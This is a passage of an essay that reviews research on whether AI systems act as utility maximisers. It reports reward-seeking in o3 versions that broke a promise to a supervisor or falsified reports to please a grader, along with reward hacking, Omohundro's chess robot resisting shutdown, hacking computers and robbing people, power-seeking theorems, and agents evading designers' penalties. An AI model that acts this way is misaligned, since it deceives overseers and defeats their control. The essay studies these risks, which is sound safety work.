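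Grace also considers how an inconsistent agent would change if it became consistent. Suppose a creature trades red balls for blue ones, sometimes valuing a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen. If it becomes consistent, it will probably settle on a figure such as twelve. It is unlikely to develop unrelated desires, but it will waste less and so get what it wants more effectively. She compares an inconsistent agent to a company that keeps changing its chief executive, with each new one undoing the last one's work. If she is right, greater consistency usually makes an agent more goal-directed, provided it had goals of some kind to begin with.

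### What would we learn if the argument succeeded?

Even if an advanced AI acted as if it were maximising expected utility, it wouldn't follow that it had dangerous goals. Shah's best-known objection is that any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories, as the twitching creature's does. Bales points out that this is true even of the diner's swaps. We can give the diner a utility function that values pineapple most at one moment, onion at the next and mushroom after that, so that it gets exactly what it wants at every stage.

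Shah supports this with a thought experiment about an AI that can predict everything with certainty. Such an AI would still be dangerous if it had the wrong goals. But it would not need probabilities, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms would require little more than that its preferences be transitive. Transitivity alone does not imply that the AI would take over the world, so any argument that it would must rest on a further assumption about what it wants.

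Grace replied in an earlier piece for AI Impacts that whether an agent is consistent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent a consistent explanation for its behaviour. A diner who enjoys swapping pizza slices is consistent, while one who makes the same swaps but only wants good pizza is wasting money. The second diner has a reason to change, and changing will affect their behaviour. This is a good answer to the claim that coherence has no consequences, but it requires some way to find out an AI's preferences other than watching what it does.

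A later defender argued that developers usually reward AI systems for results, and going round in circles produces poor results, so training will tend to remove circular behaviour long before a system develops an elaborate preference for circular histories. Another reader replied that this supplies the step Shah had said was missing. Before concluding that an AI will seek resources and resist shutdown, one has to argue that it cares about outcomes. Training on results is one good reason to think it will, but that reason doesn't come from the theorems.

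Shah largely agrees, and objects only to the claim that mathematics guarantees AI will be goal-directed. According to *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* (2024), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that powerful agents will care about future states of the world at least to some extent. On this view, an agent could also care about other things, such as how it achieves its results.

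The more recent LessWrong post *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will...* describes useful agents that care about their own actions. For example, a trading system could copy the trades of a profit-maximising system when they are legal and otherwise make no trade. A utility function over histories can express this rule, just as Hibbard's could penalise lying, so the copying system can be consistent and highly competent without putting profit above the law.

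An agent can also be very capable within a narrow area. The best chess programs play far better than any human, but they consider only legal moves and never try to hack the opponent's computer. Bales describes an AI whose utility rises by 1 for every game of chess won anywhere, at any time. That AI could always use more computers and would have a reason to stay switched on. The chess programs and Bales's AI could all be expected-utility maximisers, so the difference is how much of the world their utility functions cover.

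The LessWrong post acknowledges that agents that care about their actions may be harder to train. For example, a trading firm learns its profit every day, but the courts may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. One option is to train an unrestricted system and then train a second one to imitate its acceptable actions. This might roughly double the cost, and it wouldn't help if the unrestricted system was already dangerous. Another option is MONA, a method that rewards an AI for immediate results and for an overseer's approval of its actions, but not for later results.

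An AI might also remove such restrictions when it improved itself or designed a successor. The post compares two attitudes that people have towards rules. Someone may resent having to ask for a colleague's permission and look for ways round it, but feel that being kind to their partner is part of who they are. An AI that saw its restrictions as obstacles might drop them as soon as it could, whereas one that valued them for their own sake would have a reason to pass them on to its successor. An AI with either attitude could be consistent, so developers would have to find out which one their training had produced.

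## Do today's AI systems behave like utility maximisers?

Developers train a large language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and finish tasks. They don't write a utility function into it, so they can't look up what it is for, as they could with the missile controller. Researchers instead look for signs of a utility function in the model's answers and actions.

The results seem to conflict. Language models rank outcomes quite consistently when researchers ask them to, but their mistakes on hard tasks are often erratic. At least one model also became more likely during training to do whatever it predicted would score well.

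### Rankings from forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models had to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually repeated each prompt ten times, and they swapped the order of the options, to estimate the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other.

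They then looked for utilities that would explain these probabilities. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. Suppose every variance is ½, a horse scores 1 more than a kayak, and a kayak scores 1 more than $10. The model should then choose the horse over the kayak 84% of the time, the kayak over $10 84% of the time, and the horse over $10 98% of the time. If it often took the $10 instead of the horse, no set of utilities would fit all three results well.

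The researchers tested the fitted utilities on comparisons they hadn't used for fitting, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes produced a cycle. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular.

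This is a real regularity, but some of it may come from easy questions. Almost anyone would rank $500,000 above $10 and both above an asteroid strike. There are also about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so even if only 1% of them formed cycles, there would be about 200,000 cycles. Someone trying to exploit the model as in the pizza example would need only one, provided the model acted on its answers.

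### What the fitted utilities leave open

A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't answer that two outcomes are impossible to compare. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, which made the utilities fit much better across a wide range of models.

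The even split could come from a gap in the model's preferences rather than from indifference. To tell the two apart, researchers could add $10 to one of two evenly matched outcomes and see whether the model began to favour it, as an indifferent model should. The fitting method gives every outcome a number, so it produces a complete ranking whether or not the model has one. Thornley's proposal depends on the difference between indifference and a gap.

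The distances between the utilities also depend on an assumption. The method treats a more reliable choice as evidence of a bigger difference in utility, but most people would choose $11 over $10 every time, even though they hardly care about the extra dollar. A ranking of guaranteed outcomes can't show whether the distances mean anything, so the researchers needed gambles to test that.

They therefore asked the models to compare outcomes with lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its possible results. The same was true when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average utility of each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by their chances. This is better evidence of expected-utility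 preferences than the lack of cycles, because an agent can rank guaranteed outcomes consistently and still violate the independence axiom when it compares lotteries.

Larger models also tended to value situations according to where they might lead. Each of 20 small scenarios had two starting situations, which could both lead to a good or a bad ending but with different probabilities. If one has a 70% chance of the good ending and the other 20%, and the endings are worth 1 and 0, the starting situations should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. The larger models' utilities fitted this pattern quite well. The fit was much worse when the probabilities were unrealistic, for instance when hard work reduced the chance of a promotion.

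The models' choices about time fitted the standard framework less well. Hibbard's discount γ shrinks utility by the same proportion at every step. GPT-4o instead discounted money *hyperbolically*, meaning that its discount rate was high for short delays and lower for longer ones. Suppose an agent divides the value of money by 1 + 0.1n for a wait of n months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 next month, which is worth only $982 to it. But if both payments are a year further away, it prefers to wait for the $1,080. So it will plan to wait, then abandon the plan when the time comes. Many people discount this way too. Larger models fitted the hyperbolic pattern better, so greater size did not make them more like the textbook agent in every respect.

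### How stable are the preferences?

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to the prompts altered the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put the questions after long passages about software. The utilities remained strongly correlated across these variations.

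Even when the overall correlation is strong, a particular comparison can change substantially. The paper's best-known result is that GPT-4o's answers implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. The researchers calculated this ratio by fitting a curve, a ln N + b, to the utility of N lives from each country. Suppose a is 0.5 for both countries, and one Japanese life scores 1.15 more than one American life. About ten American lives then have the same utility as one Japanese life. If a new wording reduces the difference to 0.8, the number falls to about five. The direction of the bias may be quite reliable even if the figure of ten is not.

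A prompt can also change a model's preferences greatly. The researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. Unlike the missile controller, which has one stored utility function, the same network can therefore produce many different rankings, each fairly consistent, depending on the role it plays. The utilities measured without such a prompt belong to the model's usual role as an assistant.

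The researchers did find some evidence of utilities inside the networks. They trained *linear probes*, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's internal activity, to predict the utility of each outcome. In the larger models, the probes' predictions explained the choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the answers. This makes it less likely that the utilities exist only in the researchers' description. However, a probe can find information that a network doesn't use, so this result doesn't show that the models choose by comparing these utilities and picking the highest.

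### From stated preferences to free choices

A model can rank options without acting on the ranking. To see whether models use their rankings, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is probably far better than chance if there are many paintings, but the utilities still failed to predict a large share of choices. The model also only had to name a painting, and it lost nothing whichever one it chose.

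The researchers then tried to change the utilities of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, by training it on 10,196 comparisons to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. After training, it agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6% of new questions, up from 73.2%. It chose its highest-utility option on 30.0% of open questions, down from 36.6%. Developers can therefore change a trained model's stated preferences, but much less precisely than the missile controller's designers can change a damage figure.

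Larger models also gave lower utilities to futures in which someone had reversed the models' strongest preferences. The researchers note that this doesn't mean the models actively resist such changes. All 23 models date from 2024 or earlier, and most companies' current models spend far more time acting than answering questions like these.

### Consistent mistakes and scattered ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied what models do when they fail. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time. A system that fails to pursue any goal steadily should go wrong in different ways. The researchers measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

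error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*.

Suppose two programming assistants repeatedly attempt a job that has ten tests. One always fails the same two tests. The other fails each test 20% of the time, at random. For a test that a model fails with probability q, the average squared error is q, the squared bias is q² and the variance is q(1 − q). Averaged over the ten tests, this gives:

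| | Always fails the same two tests | Fails each test 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bias² | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 80% |

The researchers applied this measure to real software problems and a related one to multiple-choice questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question.

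The clearest trend was that error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions, partly because models reason for longer about harder questions. But among attempts at the same question, those with longer than usual reasoning were also more incoherent, although they were about as accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be a sign that an attempt has run into trouble, rather than the cause.

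Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced variance, as expected from statistics. With o4-mini, the average of four answers had about a quarter of the variance of a single answer. An agent usually can't average its actions this way. When it emails a customer, for example, it has to choose one version to send.

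### What scattered mistakes can show

Error-incoherence is a proportion, so it can rise while a model improves in every way. On a single test, it equals the pass rate. A model that passes half the time has an error-incoherence of 50%, and one that passes nine times in ten has 90%, even though the second is more reliable. In the Qwen3 experiment, larger models improved fastest on the hardest questions, so a similar effect may explain part of the rise there. The effect doesn't explain the trend with reasoning length, because the models were least accurate on the questions that took the most reasoning.

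Scattered mistakes also don't show that a system has no goal. A student who badly wants to pass an exam will still guess when she doesn't know the answer, and may guess differently each time. Low error-incoherence doesn't show that a system has a goal either. A missile controller that only follows a fixed firing threshold is perfectly consistent but contains no utilities.

Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear correct answers and believe that the models' training objectives matched these answers reasonably well. They acknowledge that the result could differ with a badly specified objective. As models improve, both the variance and the failure to learn the training objective should shrink, and the remaining error would come mostly from flaws in the objective itself. For example, a model trained to win approval for a drug might become very consistent at hiding side effects.

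They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence supports this for difficult tasks where the developers have trained the model towards the right result. It is much less informative about tasks where a model can easily get a high score by doing the wrong thing.

### Models trained to imitate an optimiser

In a further experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small language models to copy a program that really does optimise. The program had to find the lowest point of a mathematical valley:

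f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here b is the lowest point and the matrix A determines the valley's shape. The researchers made the valley curve 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another, which makes it awkward to descend. The program took fixed-length steps downhill from many random starting points, and the models learned to predict each step as a string of digits. The researchers then let the models descend by following their own predictions.

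Larger models ended closer to the bottom on average, and their paths varied less, but the bias shrank much faster than the variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 3, while a large one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2. The large model's total error is a quarter of the small one's, but its error-incoherence is 67% instead of 25%. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

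However, the training rewarded the models for copying individual steps, not for reaching the bottom. A small mistake could take a model to a place where it had seen few examples, which would make its next prediction worse. Rewarding a model for where it ended up would do more to teach it to correct its course. Companies now train many models on the results of long tasks, so the experiment may be better evidence about imitation than about the agents they sell.

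The researchers also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Only a tiny fraction of the systems that could generate a series of actions optimise a fixed objective. But developers don't pick systems at random. Almost all possible programs play chess terribly, yet training regularly produces excellent chess programs. The rarity of optimisers makes them very unlikely to appear by chance, but it doesn't show how strongly training on results pushes towards them.

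### Models that follow the grader

During reinforcement learning, a *grader* scores a model's work, often by running automatic tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether this training teaches a model to aim for the grader's approval instead of what its users or developers want, a tendency the researchers call *reward-seeking*. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and similar behaviour.

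A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives a simple example. A user asked a partly trained version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned about this and answered 4.

Such cases are suggestive, but a model can follow a grader without mentioning it, and it may treat a prompt about graders as a test. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training two copies of it, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded programming style A and users preferred style B. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy uses style A 70% of the time and the second uses it 30% of the time, the gap of 40 percentage points measures how strongly the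 model favours the grader's preference over the users'.

The two sides have to disagree because a model that learns only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too. The researchers also kept descriptions of how AI models behave out of the documents, so that the model couldn't simply copy them.

They tested the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It mostly identified whom each model had learned to please, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. For a similar pair based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15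 points.

### Honesty that depends on the score

The main experiment used four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader on average across 14 sets of programming tasks, though the increase was clear in some sets and uncertain in others. They resolved conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law much as the earlier versions did, so they had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

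Højmark and colleagues then gave the earliest and latest versions a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| What the model had learned that the grader rewards | Early version | Late version |
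|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Before training on any documents, the late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it much more honest, even though its documents said the company's leaders wanted the task finished. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

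This is good evidence that the late version responded to what it believed about the grader, but not that it was a reward maximiser in the full sense. A full reward maximiser would also give up reward now for more later, and might try to take control of the grader. In the promise task, the model only had to do what would score well at that moment. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. The researchers describe reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. The versions they tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released.

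Reward-seeking also differs from *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a boat-racing program that learned to spin in circles to collect points. The program was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. By contrast, a programming assistant might decide not to cheat only because it expects the grader to notice. It is reward-seeking even though it behaves as intended, so counting cases of cheating won't reveal its reward-seeking.

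### Does the result hold for other models?

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training differed from o3's, so this doesn't overturn the original result, but it does show that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers doesn't always make a model follow its grader.

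Reward hacking also varies between model families. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce it with about 750 programming problems and 26 ways to cheat. This was harder than expected, perhaps because Qwen 3 models tended not to generalise cheating from one problem to another. The gpt-oss models generalised it much more readily.

More recent commercial models show signs of grader awareness. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected it in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader, and suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone because it shows the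 model was using the information. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model the evaluator METR had tested in its standard agent set-up, although cheating alone does not show reward-seeking.

Researchers are trying to explain when training favours reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

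Training on a variety of tasks could favour reward-seeking over task-specific habits. Suppose that each round of training doubles the strength of any habit that earned a high score, and that reward-seeking starts out a hundredth as strong as each task-specific habit. After ten rounds on one kind of task, reward-seeking and the habit suited to that task have both doubled ten times, so reward-seeking is still a hundred times weaker. If the ten rounds instead cover ten different kinds of task, each task-specific habit doubles only once. Reward-seeking works on all of them and doubles ten times, which makes it about five times as strong as any task-specific habit.

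The same reasoning applies to a sincere wish to do what users want, since that also works on many kinds of task. Training would favour reward-seeking over this wish only when the grader rewards something that users don't want. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also says it is far from certain that training will produce reward-seekers, or related systems that aim to do well in training for other reasons.

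### How one model can fit all these findings

An AI system could state consistent preferences, respond strongly to its grader and make incoherent errors. For example, a programming assistant might say, every time someone asks, that it would rather keep a promise than finish a job, but break its promise when it thinks that only the tests affect its score. When the job is too hard, it might fail in a different way on each attempt.

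The promise experiment shows how closely these properties can interact. If we count honesty as the correct behaviour and treat the task as a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. The late version of o3 failed 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, which gives an error-incoherence of 13%. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it failed 9% of the time, which gives 91%. The same model's dishonesty therefore looks like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal in the first case and an occasional accident in the second.

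Reward-seeking might make stated preferences more consistent. Højmark and colleagues found a model reasoning that it should side with users because graders would reward that answer. If a model treats every forced choice as a test, it may give the answers it expects a good assistant to give. Those answers could form a consistent ranking and still poorly predict what the model does when working on a task.

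Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current AI systems as "still somewhat incoherent", but increasingly like an effort to perform well in training and evaluations. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) suggests describing models in terms of patterns, which are smaller units of computation that are activated by particular situations and influence what the model does. One pattern might lead the model to make tests pass whenever it can see them, while another might keep the model's tone polite in conversation. A model made of many such patterns could look like a utility maximiser on the tasks that trained them but fit no simple utility function elsewhere.

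A better test for utility maximisation would compare a model's stated preferences with its actions in situations where the two might differ. Researchers could use forced choices to estimate how many hours the model must save a user before it chooses to break a promise. They could then give it real jobs in which breaking a promise would save different amounts of time, while varying what it believed about the grader. If the same trade-off predicted its actions across all these jobs, the model would be behaving much like a utility maximiser. Judging by the evidence from o3, the model's beliefs about the grader would probably change the trade-off.

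## Does knowing the utility function make an agent predictable?

The designers of an explicit utility maximiser could look up its goal in its utility function, which nobody could do with o3. Some supporters of the design expect this to make its behaviour easier to foresee. Omohundro, whose *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) considered AI systems that can rewrite their own programs, acknowledged in a 2007 talk that such a system might seem the least predictable of all, because people could understand it today and find tomorrow that it had changed. He answered that it would change almost everything except its utility function.

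An agent judges any change to itself by the utility function it has now. Omohundro compares the agent to someone deciding whether to try crack cocaine. They might be in bliss as an addict, but they refuse because it would be a terrible life by their present values. Hibbard proves a version of this for an idealised agent that has unlimited computing power and that the world can affect only through its observations. If the agent changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement, it never replaces its decision rule. He has no such proof for a real machine, which has to approximate its calculations and runs on hardware that others can damage or alter.

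### Predicting the moves and predicting the result

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but had good reason to expect them to lead towards a win. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, write that as a chess program gets stronger, the result becomes easier to predict even as its moves become harder to predict. They expect the same of a powerful AI with a fixed goal.

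If you play chess against a program far better than you, you can predict only the parts of the result that its utility function covers. You know that it will checkmate you, but not how many pawns you will have left, because it gives your pawns weight only as far as they affect the win. This is harmless in chess, but an AI acting in the world might treat houses and farmland as the chess program treats pawns, so people also need to know what it will do to things that its utility function ignores.

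### The chess robot

Omohundro's best-known example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good opponents. Its designers have given it no instinct for self-preservation, but it would win no more games if it were unplugged, so it tries to stop anyone from unplugging it. It also resists being made to play draughts, because that would leave less time for chess. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to break into other people's computers. Money would buy chess books, lessons and hardware, so it considers robbing people at cash machines.

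These are *instrumental actions*, which an agent takes because they help it reach its goal. Omohundro calls the tendencies behind them "drives" and expects them in almost any advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Hibbard prefers the term "actions", because a utility maximiser has no separate drive that could conflict with its utility function. It protects itself or gathers resources only when it calculates that this will raise expected utility.

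Hibbard saw a harmless version of this in a program he wrote in 1980 to play the board game Othello. The program scored positions by adding up several features, whose weights it learned. It improved greatly when he added a feature that counted the program's available moves minus its opponent's. Its human opponents often had only one or two legal moves, and nobody in his department could beat it. The program had learned that keeping its own options open and limiting its opponent's helped it win.

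Knowing the exact utility function makes such predictions more precise. If the chess robot values only games won by the original machine, it will do almost anything to protect that machine. If it values good chess played by anyone, it cares less about its own survival, and would even give up its resources to a better player that it trusted to keep playing. If it values games won by its copies, it will probably make a great many copies. An observer who knew only that the robot liked chess could not predict which of these it would do.

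### A model of an agent that gathers resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned part of Omohundro's argument into mathematics. Their model divides the universe into n regions. At each step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. Actions can change a region's state, and can use up or produce resources. The agent's utility depends only on the final state s, and is the sum of a separate score for each region:

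U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is *indifferent* to a region if that region's score is the same whatever state it is in. It may still have reason to extract resources there. Suppose it can do so in a way that eventually recovers the resources it spends, as solar panels eventually generate as much energy as was used to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the region's resources would let the agent reach a higher utility than it could without them, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.

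The result also holds if the agent cares slightly about the region. Suppose the region's best and worst states differ in score by Δ. The agent still takes the resources if they would let it gain more than Δ elsewhere.

To illustrate this, they describe a toy universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Suppose people live in a region that reads 0110 and want it to stay that way. A second region reads 0000, and the agent gets one point for every 1 there at the end. Using only the second region, it can burn two bits and flip the other two, for a score of 2. If it also burns the people's four bits, it can flip all four of its own and score 4. What happens to the people's region depends on how the agent values it (X marks a burnt bit):

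| What the agent gets from the people's region | How the region ends up | Agent's total score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | XXXX | 4 |
| 0.3 points for each 1 | XXXX | 4 |
| 10 points for each 1 | 1111 | 41 |
| 3 points if it still reads 0110 | 0110 | 5 |

An agent that cares a great deal about the wrong feature of the region can therefore be as destructive as one that doesn't care about the region at all. The people keep their region only in the last row, where the agent values what they value, and values it at more than the 2 points it could gain by burning their bits.

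Benson-Tilsen and Soares reject the argument, made by some writers, that powerful AI would ignore people because resources are so plentiful elsewhere. They reply that the agent can take those resources and people's too. It would leave the Earth alone only if stripping it took more resources than it yielded, which they think unlikely, since each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. The agent in their model also trades with people only while trade yields more than force, so the usefulness of trade doesn't ensure the cooperation that other writers expected. If trade brings in 10 units of resources, and seizing people's goods brings in 50 but uses up 45 in fighting, the agent trades. If it becomes strong enough to win using only 5, it seizes the goods instead.

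Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their proofs are simple and that their model assumes an agent that can find the best strategy, stands outside the world it acts on, and faces no rivals except those whose behaviour it can predict. They are confident that a sufficiently powerful approximate maximiser would strip a region of its resources if it could work out how. However, the model doesn't show how capable a machine must be before it starts behaving this way, so a factory owner couldn't use it to predict whether next year's robot will try to disable its off switch.

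### Does power-seeking follow by default?

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) instead asked what is best for most possible goals. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. If its goal is equally likely to rank the four outcomes in any order, it will need to stay on to reach its top outcome three times in four. Their theorems generalise this idea to larger environments with suitable symmetries, where keeping more options open is best for most goals.

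"Most" here means we count a goal and every version of it with the outcomes swapped around as equally typical, but developers don't choose goals by shuffling outcomes. If they train agents on thousands of tasks in which the agents stop when asked, far more than one in four of the trained agents may have goals that rank stopping first. Training could also make such goals rarer, for example if it penalised every unfinished task. The theorems give us reason to worry about a goal chosen blindly, but to predict what a particular machine will do, we need evidence about how its developers chose or trained its goal.

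Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. He doubts that the claim helps much with prediction, because without knowing an agent's goals, one can't always say which of its options gives it more power. For instance, the chess robot might have to choose between a large computer and a seat on the committee that writes the rules of chess. The computer gives it more power to win under the present rules, but the seat might be worth more if it let the robot change what counts as a win. Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with that much power could have both the computer and the seat.

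*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also objects that an agent may not pursue power even when power would make its goal easier to achieve, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that the agent would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power.

The objection is strong against the loose argument that every AI will seize power because power is useful. It is weaker when applied to an explicit maximiser with a simple utility function, which weighs all its concerns in one sum and gives no weight to anything its designers left out. The chess robot, for example, has no other goal to sacrifice. If its designers add a concern for people, Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result about partial concern applies, and the outcome depends on whether the weight on that concern exceeds what the robot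 could gain by ignoring it.

### Is this a useful kind of predictability?

A critic could say that this is the wrong kind of predictability and doesn't count in the agent's favour. People wanted to know what a useful machine would do for them, but the most confident predictions are about how it will resist them and take their resources.

Defenders of the analysis can answer that it lets designers foresee a danger and prepare for it before an accident happens. Omohundro wanted people to understand why the chess robot would resist before they built powerful machines and assumed they could always switch them off. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude from their model that developers can either avoid building powerful maximisers, perhaps by limiting how hard a system optimises, or give the maximiser a utility function that ranks outcomes correctly in the regions where people live. Someone could accept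 this argument for studying utility maximisers and still refuse to build one.

Another objection is that we can predict very little from the fact that an agent maximises utility, as the twitching creature showed. Hibbard's utility function that penalises lying could also penalise spying and manipulation. One could even write a utility function that gives an agent a utility of 1 for switching itself off and 0 for everything else. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems don't cover every such function, because in their model utility depends on the final state of each region and not on how the agent brought it about.

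Omohundro accepts that there are exceptions, such as agents that want to destroy themselves or squander their resources, but regards them as irrelevant to practical technology. Cision's press release about his later work, *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, quotes him as saying that "most simple utility functions will cause harmful behaviour". His claim is therefore about the functions people are likely to write when they want a machine to get something done. This is a reasonable worry about goals such as winning games or maximising profits, which always leave room for more. It is less convincing for a goal such as adding up this month's invoices without using any other computer. The prediction of harmful behaviour depends on the content of the utility function and the opportunities open to the agent, so it doesn't follow merely from the fact that an agent maximises expected utility.

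### Penalties that the robot gets round

If harmful behaviour comes from the content of the function, designers might hope to remove it by subtracting utility for anything they dislike. Omohundro imagines them trying to stop the chess robot from robbing people at cash machines:

| What the designers penalise | What the robot might do instead |
|---|---|
| Coming within ten feet of a cash machine | Rob people from just outside that distance |
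| Stealing money | Steal something else, or find a way of taking money that doesn't count as stealing |
| Taking things by force | Hire other people to do it |

Each penalty works as written. It lowers the score of one kind of plan, and the robot switches to the best remaining plan. Suppose robbing people beside the machine would bring the robot 100 extra wins, robbing them from further away 95, stealing chess computers 80, hiring a thief 70 and giving chess lessons 20. The designers want it to give lessons, but it will do so only after they have penalised every plan worth more than 20 wins, including the ones they haven't thought of. A more capable robot will think of more plans, so making it better at chess may make the designers' list of penalties less complete.

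A single penalty on any loss the robot causes to anyone would rule out all the thefts in the table. But it would be too broad, like "don't harm anyone" in Hibbard's Omniscience example, because it would also stop the robot from beating opponents who had paid to enter a tournament.

Omohundro suggests starting with tightly restricted systems, such as ones that run only on particular hardware, for a fixed time, with a fixed supply of energy. Engineers could try to prove mathematically that such a system would stay within its limits, allowing for a small probability of accidents such as a cosmic ray changing a bit in its memory. People could then use these systems to help design more powerful ones. But the proof would apply to a formal model of the hardware, and a system whose goal conflicted with its limits would have a reason to look for differences between the model and the real machine.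 He therefore also wants systems that are willing to obey their limits. Such restrictions make behaviour more predictable by removing options, which also makes the machine less useful when something unexpected happens.

### Agents that deceive themselves

A utility function can also fail because the agent interferes with its own observations. In a 1954 experiment, James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats and let them press a lever to stimulate their own brains. In later experiments, rats pressed such levers until they starved. The computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described an artificial equivalent called the *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent replace what it observes with anything it likes.

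Consider a reinforcement learner that can earn a reward of up to 1 at each step. With the box, it can always show itself the top reward. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it would earn honestly if the box did exist. Ring and Orseau's argument compares two bounds:

value of using the box ≥ P

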